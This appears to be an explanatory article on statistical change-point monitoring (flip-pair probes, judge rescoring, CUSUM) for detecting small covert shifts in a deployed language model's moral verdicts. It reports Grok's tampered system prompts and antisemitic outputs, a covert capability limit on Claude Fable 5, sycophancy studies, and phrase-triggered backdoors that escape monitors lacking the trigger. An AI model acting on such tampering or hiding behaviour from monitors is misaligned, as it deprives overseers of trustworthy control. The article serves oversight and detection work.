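# Statistical monitoring for small covert shifts in a deployed model's value judgments

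## What is a covert shift in a model's moral verdicts, and does it happen?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that replies to what a user writes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on such models. People ask them moral questions, on subjects from family quarrels to assisted dying, and companies build them into products that screen content or give advice. The company behind a model can change it after release and may not disclose the change. Statistical monitoring of moral judgments means repeatedly asking a deployed model moral questions and testing whether its answers still follow the pattern they did when the model was approved. The techniques belong to change-point detection, a branch of statistics that factories and hospitals have long used to catch small changes in noisy processes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published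 a calibrated detector of this kind running on a deployed model's moral judgments, so the case for one rests on established theory and on measurements of related behaviour.

A model might call a certain act wrong in 80% of its replies before an update and 77% after it. A single reply reveals almost nothing about the change, because both versions usually answer "wrong" and both sometimes do not. A hundred replies hardly help, because an unchanged model could by chance say "wrong" anywhere from about 72 to 88 times. With ten thousand replies, chance accounts for less than one percentage point either way, so a fall to 77% stands out. A popular chatbot gives far more replies than that, but they go to different people, each of whom sees one or two. Across a million conversations about the act, about 30,000 fewer replies would call it wrong.

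A *verdict* is a model's recorded judgment on a moral question, and it counts as a random draw because the same question can get different answers. A *probe* is one question put to the model for monitoring. A *battery* is a fixed collection of probes that together measure one or more values, such as honesty or respect for life. The *baseline* is the distribution of answers expected when nothing has changed, which in the example is "wrong" four times in five. *Drift* is a change in the distribution of verdicts, whatever its cause, and *tampering* is drift that someone caused on purpose and without authority. Statistics can establish drift, but determining whether it is tampering takes access logs and an investigation into who did what and with whose permission.

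A monitor of this kind can raise a *false alarm* when an unchanged model happens to produce an odd run of answers. It can also be slow to detect a real change, and its *detection delay* is the average number of probes between the change and the alarm. Setting the alarm to go off on weaker evidence shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. This tradeoff is severe for a drop from 80% to 77%, because an alarm based on a few dozen answers would mostly reflect chance.

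### How verdicts come to change

The quickest way to change a model's moral verdicts is to edit its system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. In February 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told users that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI patched this within days. Futurism's *Get Grokked* then found Grok deflecting the question because of a one-line instruction to reply that "as an AI you are not allowed to make that choice".

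A provider can also put a newer model behind an old name. Some names are designed to always point to the latest version, while others include a date, which implies that the model will not change.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. It can affect answers on subjects the examples don't cover. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes experiments in which training on insecure computer code made a model behave badly on unrelated questions. A business that fine-tunes a model for customer service could shift the model's moral answers without ever thinking about them.

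Attackers can also exploit training data. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) list insiders, a bad update and a compromised supply chain as ways a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, could get into a served model. If the behaviour appears only when a question contains a particular phrase, a monitor whose test questions lack that phrase will not detect it.

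A shift may also come from changes to the serving stack, the software and machines that run the model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that providers may save money by running a copy with lower-precision weights, or switch to a lighter model at busy hours. The people who make such changes need not have any view about ethics.

An operator can combine several of these methods and confine them to chosen topics. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it at first deliberately weakened the model's help on some questions about building advanced AI, without telling users. The system card, quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, named "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as the means. (Steering vectors are adjustments to a model's internal activity while it composes an answer.) Anthropic retreated after criticism, as Goldman (2026) reported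 in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The change affected capability rather than moral verdicts, and it wasn't tampering because the company had authorized it, but the same tools would work on moral questions.

### Who could watch, and what they would see

The developer is best placed to detect a shift because it holds the weights and can read the model's internal activity directly. It should also have a record of every change, though in one of the Grok incidents described below, the change bypassed the review process meant to catch it.

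Customers who build on a model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions and collect replies. All of them get text, and some also get token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment. With these probabilities, a monitor can learn from one request that "wrong" had an 80% chance, which would take many repeated requests to estimate from text alone. But Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return them on request. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) needed token probabilities, so it left out Anthropic's Claude, which did not provide them. It also ran its five models with reasoning switched off, because the probabilities cannot be extracted after a model has deliberated.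 An outside monitor of moral verdicts should therefore expect to work from text when a model reasons before it answers.

What a regulator can see depends on what the law lets it demand. Chauvin and colleagues observe that, in practice, regulators assess compliance at the start and then assume the API keeps serving the same model.

People who use a chatbot through its website or app are the least able to detect a shift, because they control neither the model version nor the system prompt. Published system prompts help a little. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic published the prompts of its chat products and committed to logging changes, and that xAI posted Grok's. It found no such transparency for the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Testing a model through the API is also no substitute for testing it on the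 website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT-4o both ways and recorded nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, even though OpenAI offered that endpoint for evaluating the chat product.

### Changes between named versions

Evidence that models change goes back to 2023. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks, including sensitive questions and opinion surveys. In their best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved greatly. They traced part of the fall to a weaker tendency to follow requests for step-by-step reasoning, so a change in how the model followed instructions showed up as a change in accuracy. Kaplan notes that they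 also measured how often a version disagreed with itself when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. To show drift, a difference between versions must exceed this kind of background disagreement.

Kaplan cites Naser's *Tracing Moral Value Drift across Large Language Model Generations* (2026), which tracked moral values across released versions of 14 models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families and finds that their value profiles shift between releases and generally become more similar in later ones. In *The Moving Target* (2026), Fan, Li and colleagues audited three generations of each of four open model families. Across 36,000 individual decisions on trustworthiness tests, they found that differences between neighbouring generations were well above what they would expect if the models had not changed.

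However, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) reported mostly stable profiles, both within and across models, after giving moral vignettes to models on six platforms.

All of this concerns releases that customers can tell apart. When the name or date changes, a careful customer knows to test again and can often keep using the old version for a while. Customers get no such warning if a model changes under the same name, and there is less evidence that such changes happen.

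### Changes under one name

xAI has publicly explained three incidents from 2025 in which Grok ran with a modified system prompt on the social network X. It blamed two on employees and one on an update.

In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. They could see it because xAI had left the prompt open to view. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes posts by xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help. xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out.

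In May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the existing review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on and to set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems miss. By xAI's account, the February and May incidents both fit the definition of tampering.

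Late on 7 July 2025, an update to code upstream of Grok restored a set of discarded instructions, and for 16 hours the chatbot posted antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. xAI's engineers removed instructions experimentally to find the ones responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that these included a line telling Grok not to fear offending the politically correct and another telling it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances". The second reads like harmless style advice, which suggests that the wording of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect on values. Publishing the prompts did not expose the problem. Willison, a software developer who follows such disclosures, looked for the line about political correctness in xAI's published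 prompt history and did not find it.

The three Grok incidents show that unauthorized and accidental changes reach the public. They are weak evidence of how often small changes do, because users noticed all three by reading the model's responses, and no single response would reveal that a model had become three percentage points more lenient.

Kirgis and colleagues took 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, mania and similar themes, had another model play a suggestible user for 20 turns, and scored the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. They compared their runs from early October 2025 with runs of the same prompts from mid-August, using one fixed version of GPT-5 as the grader. Under the API name gpt-5-chat-latest, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about tenfold in August, and helpful outweighed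 harmful by a similar factor in October. Scores for ChatGPT-4o barely changed between the same two dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure produced the result. OpenAI's documentation says that gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so users had no assurance that the model would stay the same. Because the comparison covers only two dates, it cannot show whether the change came in one step or several. It also measured conduct in conversation rather than moral verdicts.

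The study closest to the opening example of a covert shift is Vasilyev (2026), *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. Twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions of US presidents and 15 imagined reforms by their long-run effect on the country. These are policy judgments with a large moral component. On the whole, the scores held steady. For most configurations, scores given 25 days apart differed less than scores from different companies' chatbots.

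Three times, though, the judgments shifted when the service changed. Mistral's chatbot became milder and less confident on the day its interface migrated to a new system. Users saw the migration mainly as a renamed option. Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff on six days, and on those days it rated the reforms as less beneficial and gave twice as many presidential actions a score of zero.

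Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September, at both of the effort settings that Vasilyev tested. At the lower setting, the share of actions scored zero rose from 0.3% to 8%, and confidence fell by about half a point on a five-point scale. The length of its comments, its stated knowledge cutoff and Anthropic's published system prompt all stayed the same, so none of them revealed the shift. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and its cause is unknown. Vasilyev chose the five days after looking at the data, which exaggerates any contrast, so the significance test compares all days before the release with all days after it. In that test, 11 of 12 measures still differed at the 5% level.

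Vasilyev also cites Cen and colleagues, who put questions to a dozen models on nearly every day of the 2024 US election season. The answers sometimes drifted slowly and sometimes jumped, and some of the jumps coincided with no known update. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, therefore treats the serving date as part of what a moral test measures. The Opus episode was still far larger than a drop from 80% to 77%. Vasilyev identified it only afterwards, from a month of daily averages, and warned that smaller changes may have gone unnoticed.

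## How can a moral verdict be measured reliably enough to monitor?

The simplest probe describes an act, asks whether the model approves of it, and accepts only "yes" or "no". These replies are easy to count, but a "yes" can have several causes. The model may approve of the act. It may also tend to choose the word "yes", to choose whichever option the question lists first, or to affirm statements rather than deny them. An update that alters any of these tendencies changes the share of "yes" replies, and on a chart this looks the same as a change in values.

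Survey researchers have long known that the form of a question shapes the answer. Huang worked out how to separate a language model's moral judgment from the form in which the model delivers it.

### Asking the question both ways

Take the act that a model calls wrong 80% of the time. A monitor can put half its probes as "Is this act wrong?" and half as "Is this act acceptable?" A "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second express the same judgment. Huang calls two such forms a *flip pair*. Write p₊ for the probability of "yes" to the first and p₋ for the probability of "no" to the second. Then

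z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

The sum z estimates the model's stance on a scale from −1 (it never condemns the act) to 1 (it always does). A bias toward answering "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋, so it roughly cancels in z and shows up in b. A change of stance moves both probabilities in the same direction, so it cancels in b.

| | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
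| After an update that makes "yes" less likely | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| After an update that makes the model more lenient | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0 |

A monitor that uses only the question of whether the act is wrong records a fall from 80% to 77% in both cases. In the first case, an alarm about values would be false because only b has changed.

Splitting the probes between two forms does not reduce sensitivity here. A real three-point shift moves z by 0.06, twice as much as it moves either probability, and the random error in z is also twice what a single probability would have if all the probes used one form.

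The cancellation is only approximate, though. Huang models the replies with a logistic curve, p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ is the logistic function, θ is the stance, m is the push from the answer form and s sets how sharply the reply switches as the stance crosses the balance point. In this model, a push that lowers p₊ from 0.80 to 0.77 raises p₋ to 0.827 rather than the 0.83 needed for exact cancellation, so z falls by a negligible 0.003. But a push strong enough to lower p₊ to 0.30 would cut z from 0.60 to about 0.27 with no change in stance. So b needs its own chart, and a large move in b is a reason to distrust z.

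The method also assumes that the two questions are true opposites. A model that judges an act to be neither wrong nor quite acceptable could answer "no" to both, and forced yes/no answers cannot fully distinguish this judgment from a bias towards answering "no".

### How large the biases are

Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. The test used 20 established dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistributing money and assisted dying. Each dilemma was a choice between breaking a moral rule to serve the greater good and keeping the rule. Huang asked 1,353,104 questions, each in a new conversation. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about veterinary practice, so the main results use the other 18.

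To separate a word's effect from that of its position, Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first. Reversing the printed order reverses a bias towards a position but not a bias towards a word. Another set of questions used neutral labels, with "A" standing for yes in some and for no in others. *Verdict attachment* is the preference for giving the affirmative verdict itself that remains once words, labels and positions balance out.

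Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off showed the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible pull. When "yes" came first, the model usually answered "no" both when asked whether it approved of a course of action and when asked whether it opposed the same course, so its "yes" answers would be a poor measure of its ethics. The bias combined a pull of −0.70 towards the word "no" with a pull of −0.21 towards the option printed last.

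GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had the opposite problem. With reasoning off, its apparent bias was only −0.08, small enough to pass an ordinary flip test, but its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study. The attachment figure depends on the wording, however. When Huang reversed the questions by rewriting them entirely instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", it fell to +0.13, with an interval that included zero. Monitoring can work with a bias of unknown size if the bias stays constant, but results from before and after a change in wording aren't comparable.

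Reasoning also changed the biases. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a reasoning budget cut its apparent bias from −0.91 to −0.22. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5% of calls at the "low" setting, so a monitor should log how much reasoning took place as well as how much it requested.

Huang also tried two ways of avoiding yes/no answers. In one, models rated how acceptable each course of action was on a numerical scale, with 24 versions of the scale that varied its range, wording and direction. The stance was the rating of one course minus the rating of the other. Stances from logically equivalent versions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, far less than the worst yes/no biases.

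In the other, the model said in its own words what it would do, and a *judge model*, a second model that labels or scores the first one's answers, recorded which course the first had chosen. Judges from two model families both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never recorded opposite choices for the same reply. In the median configuration, the stances from free text had a correlation of 0.87 with both those from the graded scale and z. This is good evidence that the three methods measure the same thing, but it concerns how a model ranks dilemmas, and a method that ranks them well can still miss a three-point shift.

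### How much an unchanged model appears to move

A *null test* compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran a null test on 40 combinations of model, fine-tuning and settings, each of which answered every question about self-interest twice. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. If it had excluded zero in ten, the intervals would have been too narrow, and the monitor would have flagged drift that was not there.

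Most of this noise comes from sampling. A model that calls an act wrong 80% of the time will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the rate then falls to 77%, new answers will match old ones about 66% of the time. Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to detect small shifts, and comparing how often each answer occurs works better.

Data from Huang support this. Three models answered part of the battery twice, with identical wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer in 97.5% of cases after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 98.8% after two. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 85.6% after 3 to 14 days. Yet Luna's average stance moved by just 0.001, and its answers matched no more often after three days than after two weeks.

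Wording is a second source of noise, and repeating the same question does not remove it. In the median configuration on the graded scale, wording accounted for 90% of the variation among equivalent versions of a question, and repeated sampling accounted for 10%. If a monitor keeps every wording fixed, the effect of each wording is present both before and after an update and mostly cancels, whereas writing new paraphrases every week adds their effects to the comparison.

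Some systems go further and replace the questions themselves. *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (Jamshidi, Wazed Nafi and colleagues, 2025) describes a "continuous" evaluation that generates its own moral scenarios and adjusts the mix after each cycle. This lets it test new kinds of scenarios, but a change in scores may come from the new questions, because there is no fixed battery for comparing a model's answers over time.

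Errors in extracting the model's answer can also distort the measurement. With Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning, the strict parser in Huang's main yes/no test failed on 2,400 of 6,912 replies. In all but one of these, the model had answered properly but put the word in bold with a full stop. The failures were more common on some forms of the question and on dilemmas where the model had a weaker stance, so an update that changed only formatting could remove some kinds of answer more than others and look like moral drift. Unreadable replies and refusals therefore need separate counts.

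The serving infrastructure also adds noise. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about three points between server instances, which is as large as the shift from 80% to 77%. A null test run in one sitting on one server would therefore understate the noise in deployment. A useful null test has to span different days and, as far as the operator can arrange, different servers.

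Client software can also interfere with the measurement. By default, Anthropic's command-line tool added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering to each of Huang's questions. A monitor can avoid this by sending its probes directly through the API.

### Drift under an unchanged name

Repeating the same questions over weeks can also reveal a real change. Huang found one in Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, but the serving layer, which includes request routing, safety classifiers and sampling, may change.

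Huang compared 768 matched trials from June and August 2026, sent through the same client under the same identifier. At the low-effort setting, the model's visible reasoning fell from 279 characters to none. With reasoning off, its bias towards one printed position fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the contrast between approving and opposing stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing the two veterinary dilemmas. The estimate of position bias comes from only 11 matched groups, but two larger comparisons showed falls of 41% to 48%. The cause cannot be determined from these data.

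These are all changes in how the model reasons, picks between printed options and refuses, not changes in stance. A chart of "yes" answers to a single form could have shown some of them as moral drift, while someone watching only the approve/oppose contrast would have concluded that nothing had happened.

### When the judge model changes

Free-text answers avoid the biases of "yes" and "no", but a judge model has to score them, and the judge's provider can also update it. If the judge becomes stricter, the monitored model appears to get worse.

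Changing the judge model or its prompt can shift scores enough to matter. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had successive judges score the same 1,498 assistant replies for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the older model a stricter scoring prompt lowered most of them by 0.04 to 0.15, and by 0.10 to 0.23 on a second set made up of summaries. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu likewise found large shifts when only the judge's prompt changed, and advises keeping the judge's version fixed and never pooling scores from different judge prompts.

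If the monitor has stored the full replies, it can separate the two causes. Suppose that an old judge labelled 80% of January's replies as condemning an act, and a new judge labels 77% of June's that way. The operator gives January's replies to the new judge. If it labels 77% of them as condemning, the judge accounts for the whole fall. If it labels 80%, the monitored model does. In general, writing J₁ and J₂ for the rates that the old and new judges record,

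J₂(June) − J₁(January) = [J₂(June) − J₂(January)] + [J₂(January) − J₁(January)].

The first bracket measures the change in the replies with the judge held fixed, and the second measures the change in the judge with the replies held fixed. A monitor that kept only the old labels could not separate these two changes.

A fixed judge can still be inaccurate. Kaplan points out that a judge's constant errors cancel when it rates a model before and after an update, unless the judge can't detect the change. The judge in that study also added little noise, accounting for 2% to 16% of the variability. When it labelled 600 stored replies twice, 98.5% of the labels matched, so adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better judge.

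Li made rescoring a continuous check by having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors, at regular intervals. The monitored model has no influence on these items, so only a change in the judge can move their scores. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five items monitored, the check caught the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on the assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, typically after about 500 items. The human labels also make it possible to tell which version of the judge is closer to human opinion, which stored replies alone cannot do.

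The anchors must reveal a change in the judge before the main monitor reacts to it. In another simulation, Li used 50 anchors and rescored one for every 20 items. The main monitor usually reacted to the altered judge first, and in 48 of 60 runs the change in the judge was wrongly attributed to the monitored model.

An average over anchors can mislead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same research proposals to old and new versions of three judge models. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, which an operator can correct by recalibrating. If a new judge ranks the items differently, no adjustment of the old scores can reproduce the new ones, and the operator has to rescore everything. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific and sensible rationale for each. Zhang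 and Yang recommend withholding such a judge. It would be especially dangerous in a drift monitor, because it would make any model look stable. The same Mistral version worked normally on code reviews, so the anchors have to resemble the replies the judge will score.

It is safest to give judges of moral verdicts a narrow task. Huang's judges recorded which of two courses a reply chose, not how ethical it was, and swapping the order of the options or replacing the labels with neutral ones reversed none of their decisions. They disagreed about whether a reply had chosen at all. On 120 deliberately difficult replies, Huang's own blind labels matched one judge 88% of the time and the other 78%, and almost every mismatch was over that same question. If a model became more evasive, more of its replies would therefore be of the kind that judges label least reliably. The neutral spell that Vasilyev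 recorded in Claude Opus 5 was a shift of that kind, though it appeared in numerical scores and needed no judge.

### What a fixed set of dilemmas can establish

Suppose a monitor asks a model about each of 18 dilemmas 1,000 times before an update and 1,000 times after it, and the average share of "wrong" verdicts falls from 80% to 77%. Sampling alone gives this difference a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the servers and the judge have not changed, the model's answers to these 18 dilemmas have almost certainly shifted.

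Whether the model has become more lenient in general is a separate question, because an update may affect some dilemmas more than others. An average fall of three points could even come from a single dilemma that fell by 54 points while the other 17 stayed put. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true change from one dilemma to another, k the number of dilemmas, n the number of answers to each one in each sample, and v the variance of a single answer. If the dilemmas are a random sample of some larger class, the estimated average change for that class has variance

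τ²/k + 2v/(kn).

Collecting more answers per dilemma shrinks only the second term. If τ is ten points, 18 dilemmas leave a standard error of about 2.4 points however often the monitor repeats them, so a three-point fall could easily result from the choice of dilemmas. Cutting the error to one point takes about 100 dilemmas. These figures assume the dilemmas are randomly sampled, but nobody has a list of all moral questions to sample from.

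Huang therefore counts dilemmas, not answers, when calculating uncertainty, and writes that the 1.35 million calls make the cell estimates stable but do not add degrees of freedom. With only 18 dilemmas, the intervals are still somewhat too narrow. In a simulation based on the study's data, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average.

Paraphrasing a dilemma doesn't add an independent one. Kaplan used six versions of each of 30 questions about self-interest but calculated intervals using a sample size of 30, because a model's answers to the six versions tend to be correlated. When each question counts only once, halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

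Huang tested how far results carry over to new dilemmas by using Claude Haiku 4.5's results on the original battery to predict its biases on ten new ones, fixing the predictions before reading any of the new yes/no answers. The average biases were close to the predictions (−0.49 against a predicted −0.44 for the answer word, and −0.32 against a predicted −0.37 for position). Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The test covered only answer form in one configuration, so it doesn't show whether a shift in stance would carry over in the same way.

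An alarm from a fixed battery of dilemmas is evidence that the model's answers to those dilemmas have changed, which is reason enough to investigate an update or hold it back. To show that the model's values have changed more broadly, the operator has to compare the updated model with the approved version on dilemmas outside the battery. The approved version may no longer be available by the time an alarm occurs, so the operator has to collect its answers to some reserve dilemmas before monitoring begins.

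## How does a change-point detector trade delay against false alarms?

To compare 18,000 verdicts from before an update with 18,000 from after, the monitor needs the update's date. A silent change has no known date, so the monitor has to keep collecting answers and checking whether the latest ones still fit the baseline. Ordinary significance tests raise too many false alarms when repeated this way. If a test wrongly flags an unchanged model 5% of the time and runs on fresh answers every day, it will raise a false alarm about every 20 days. The designer of a change-point detector first chooses how often false alarms may occur, then looks for the rule that detects a real change soonest within that limit.

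### Why a chart of daily counts misses a small shift

Walter Shewhart introduced the first control chart in 1924 for use in factories. A Shewhart chart shows the average of one batch of observations at a time, with limits usually set three standard deviations on either side of the expected value. An average outside the limits raises an alarm.

Suppose a monitor sends 200 probes a day about the act that the approved model calls wrong 80% of the time. The daily count of "wrong" verdicts averages 160 with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the limits are about 143 and 177. If the rate falls to 77%, the count averages 154 and stays inside the limits on about 96% of days, so the chart takes 24 days on average to signal the drop. An unchanged model causes a false alarm at the lower limit about once every 400 days. Someone looking at the chart might notice the change earlier, because about four in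 five counts now fall below 160, compared with fewer than half before. The alarm doesn't use that pattern because it checks each day's count separately.

Larger batches shorten the average delay. With 1,200 probes per batch and a lower limit that allows one false alarm per 100,000 probes, the delay averages about 1,900 probes, or just under ten days, if the change coincides with the start of a batch. But with batches this large, no alarm could come for up to six days, even if the model reversed every verdict.

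Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, accept that someone who can choose any batch size has little need for other charts, provided that larger batches make the averages less variable. But they point out that in many chemical processes, some of the variation affects a whole batch at once, and taking more samples from the batch does not reduce it. Kaplan found that a server can give slightly unusual readings, so a model monitor would have the same problem if all the probes in a batch reached one such server.

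### How CUSUM accumulates evidence

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954. It gives each verdict a score, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: the probability of that verdict under the changed distribution divided by its probability under the baseline. For a drop from 80% to 77% there are two possible scores:

- for "wrong", ℓ = ln(0.77/0.80) = −0.038
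- for any other verdict, ℓ = ln(0.23/0.20) = +0.140

The monitor starts with S₀ = 0 and after each probe calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ).

The detector raises an alarm when the sum Sₜ reaches the control limit h. If the first verdict is "wrong", the sum stays at zero. If the next is "not wrong", it rises to 0.140. Two more "wrong" verdicts lower it to 0.063, and another "not wrong" raises it to 0.203.

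One "not wrong" verdict raises the sum as much as 3.66 "wrong" verdicts lower it. The approved model gives four "wrong" verdicts for each "not wrong" one, so its sum tends to fall back to zero. After the change, the model gives only 3.35, so the sum tends to climb. A small excess of "not wrong" verdicts that lasts for weeks will eventually push the sum to the limit.

The floor at zero is essential. Without it, a year of normal behaviour at 200 probes a day would leave the sum at about −190, and after a real change the sum would take roughly 70,000 probes to return to zero. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) show in *Beyond boundaries* that, with the floor, Sₜ always equals the largest total score obtainable by choosing the starting point of the change with hindsight. The monitor therefore doesn't need to be given the date of the change in advance, and after an alarm, the last time the sum was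 zero is an estimate of that date.

### The best achievable delay

A detector's *false-alarm interval*, written γ, is the average number of probes between alarms when nothing has changed. Raising h makes γ longer, but it also lengthens the detection delay. How quickly evidence builds up after a change depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D, which is the average score per probe under the changed distribution:

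D = 0.77 × (−0.0382) + 0.23 × 0.1398 ≈ 0.0027.

D is small because the two distributions are so alike. When a rate p shifts by δ, D is roughly δ²/(2p(1 − p)), so it also depends on the starting rate. A fall from 98% to 95% gives about nine times as much evidence per probe as a fall from 50% to 47%.

The delay also depends on where the sum stands when the change occurs. If random variation has already raised it halfway to the limit, the alarm comes sooner. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that, for a given γ, no procedure has the shortest average delay for every possible time of change, so a designer must choose which delay to minimize. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed considering only procedures whose false-alarm interval is at least γ and minimizing the worst-case delay, which is the longest average delay over all times of change and all sequences of earlier observations. For CUSUM, the worst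 case is a change that occurs when the sum is at zero.

Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the best possible worst-case delay when γ is very large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal for every γ, if the observations are independent and both distributions are known. The result depends on using log-likelihood ratios as scores. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) compared these scores with a more intuitive one, the number of deaths minus the number expected. With both charts set to give a false alarm every 9,600 heart operations on average, the log-likelihood chart took an average of 215 operations to signal a doubling in the odds of death, and the other took 485.

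An operator who has reason to suspect a change at a particular moment, such as just after a provider announces maintenance, can start the sum halfway to the limit. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, this cuts the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4 on a standard chart. The false-alarm interval falls only from 465 observations to 430.

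### From 80% to 77%, in probes and days

Lorden's theory gives a simple formula for the delay of the best detector when γ is large:

delay ≈ ln γ / D.

If γ is 100,000 probes, then at 200 probes a day there is a false alarm every 500 days on average. Since ln 100,000 is 11.5, the formula gives a delay of about 4,240 probes, or three weeks. The formula holds in the limit as γ grows for a fixed shift size, and it greatly overestimates the delay for a shift this small.

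Two other formulas treat the sum as a continuous random path (a Brownian motion) instead of a series of small jumps:

γ ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / D and delay ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / D.

Strictly, the first formula uses the divergence in the reverse direction, which here is 0.0026 instead of 0.0027. Setting γ to 100,000 gives h ≈ 5.6, and the second formula then gives a delay of about 1,700 probes, or eight and a half days. This is about a third of the delay with the Shewhart chart of daily counts, with slightly fewer false alarms.

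Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, proved that these formulas, which earlier writers had used as approximations, become exact as the two distributions approach each other, under conditions that yes/no data satisfy. (Their main subject is an opponent who makes the shift smaller as γ grows.)

Numerical results also support the Brownian formulas. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) solves the equations for normally distributed data. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and γ = 10,000, it reports a worst-case delay of 605 observations. The formulas give the same figure, whereas ln γ / D gives 1,842. A drop from 80% to 77% is a shift of similar size, at 0.075 standard deviations per probe.

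The gap comes mostly from how Lorden's argument bounds false alarms. The argument treats CUSUM as a series of tests, with a new one starting after every probe and adding up the scores from then on. CUSUM alarms as soon as any of these tests reaches h. If nothing has changed, each test has at most an e⁻ʰ chance of ever reaching h, and Lorden showed that the average wait for the first one to do so is at least eʰ probes. Setting h = ln γ therefore guarantees the required interval. But two tests that start one probe apart share nearly all their data, so nearly always either both reach h or neither does. This leaves far fewer independent chances of a false alarm than there are tests.

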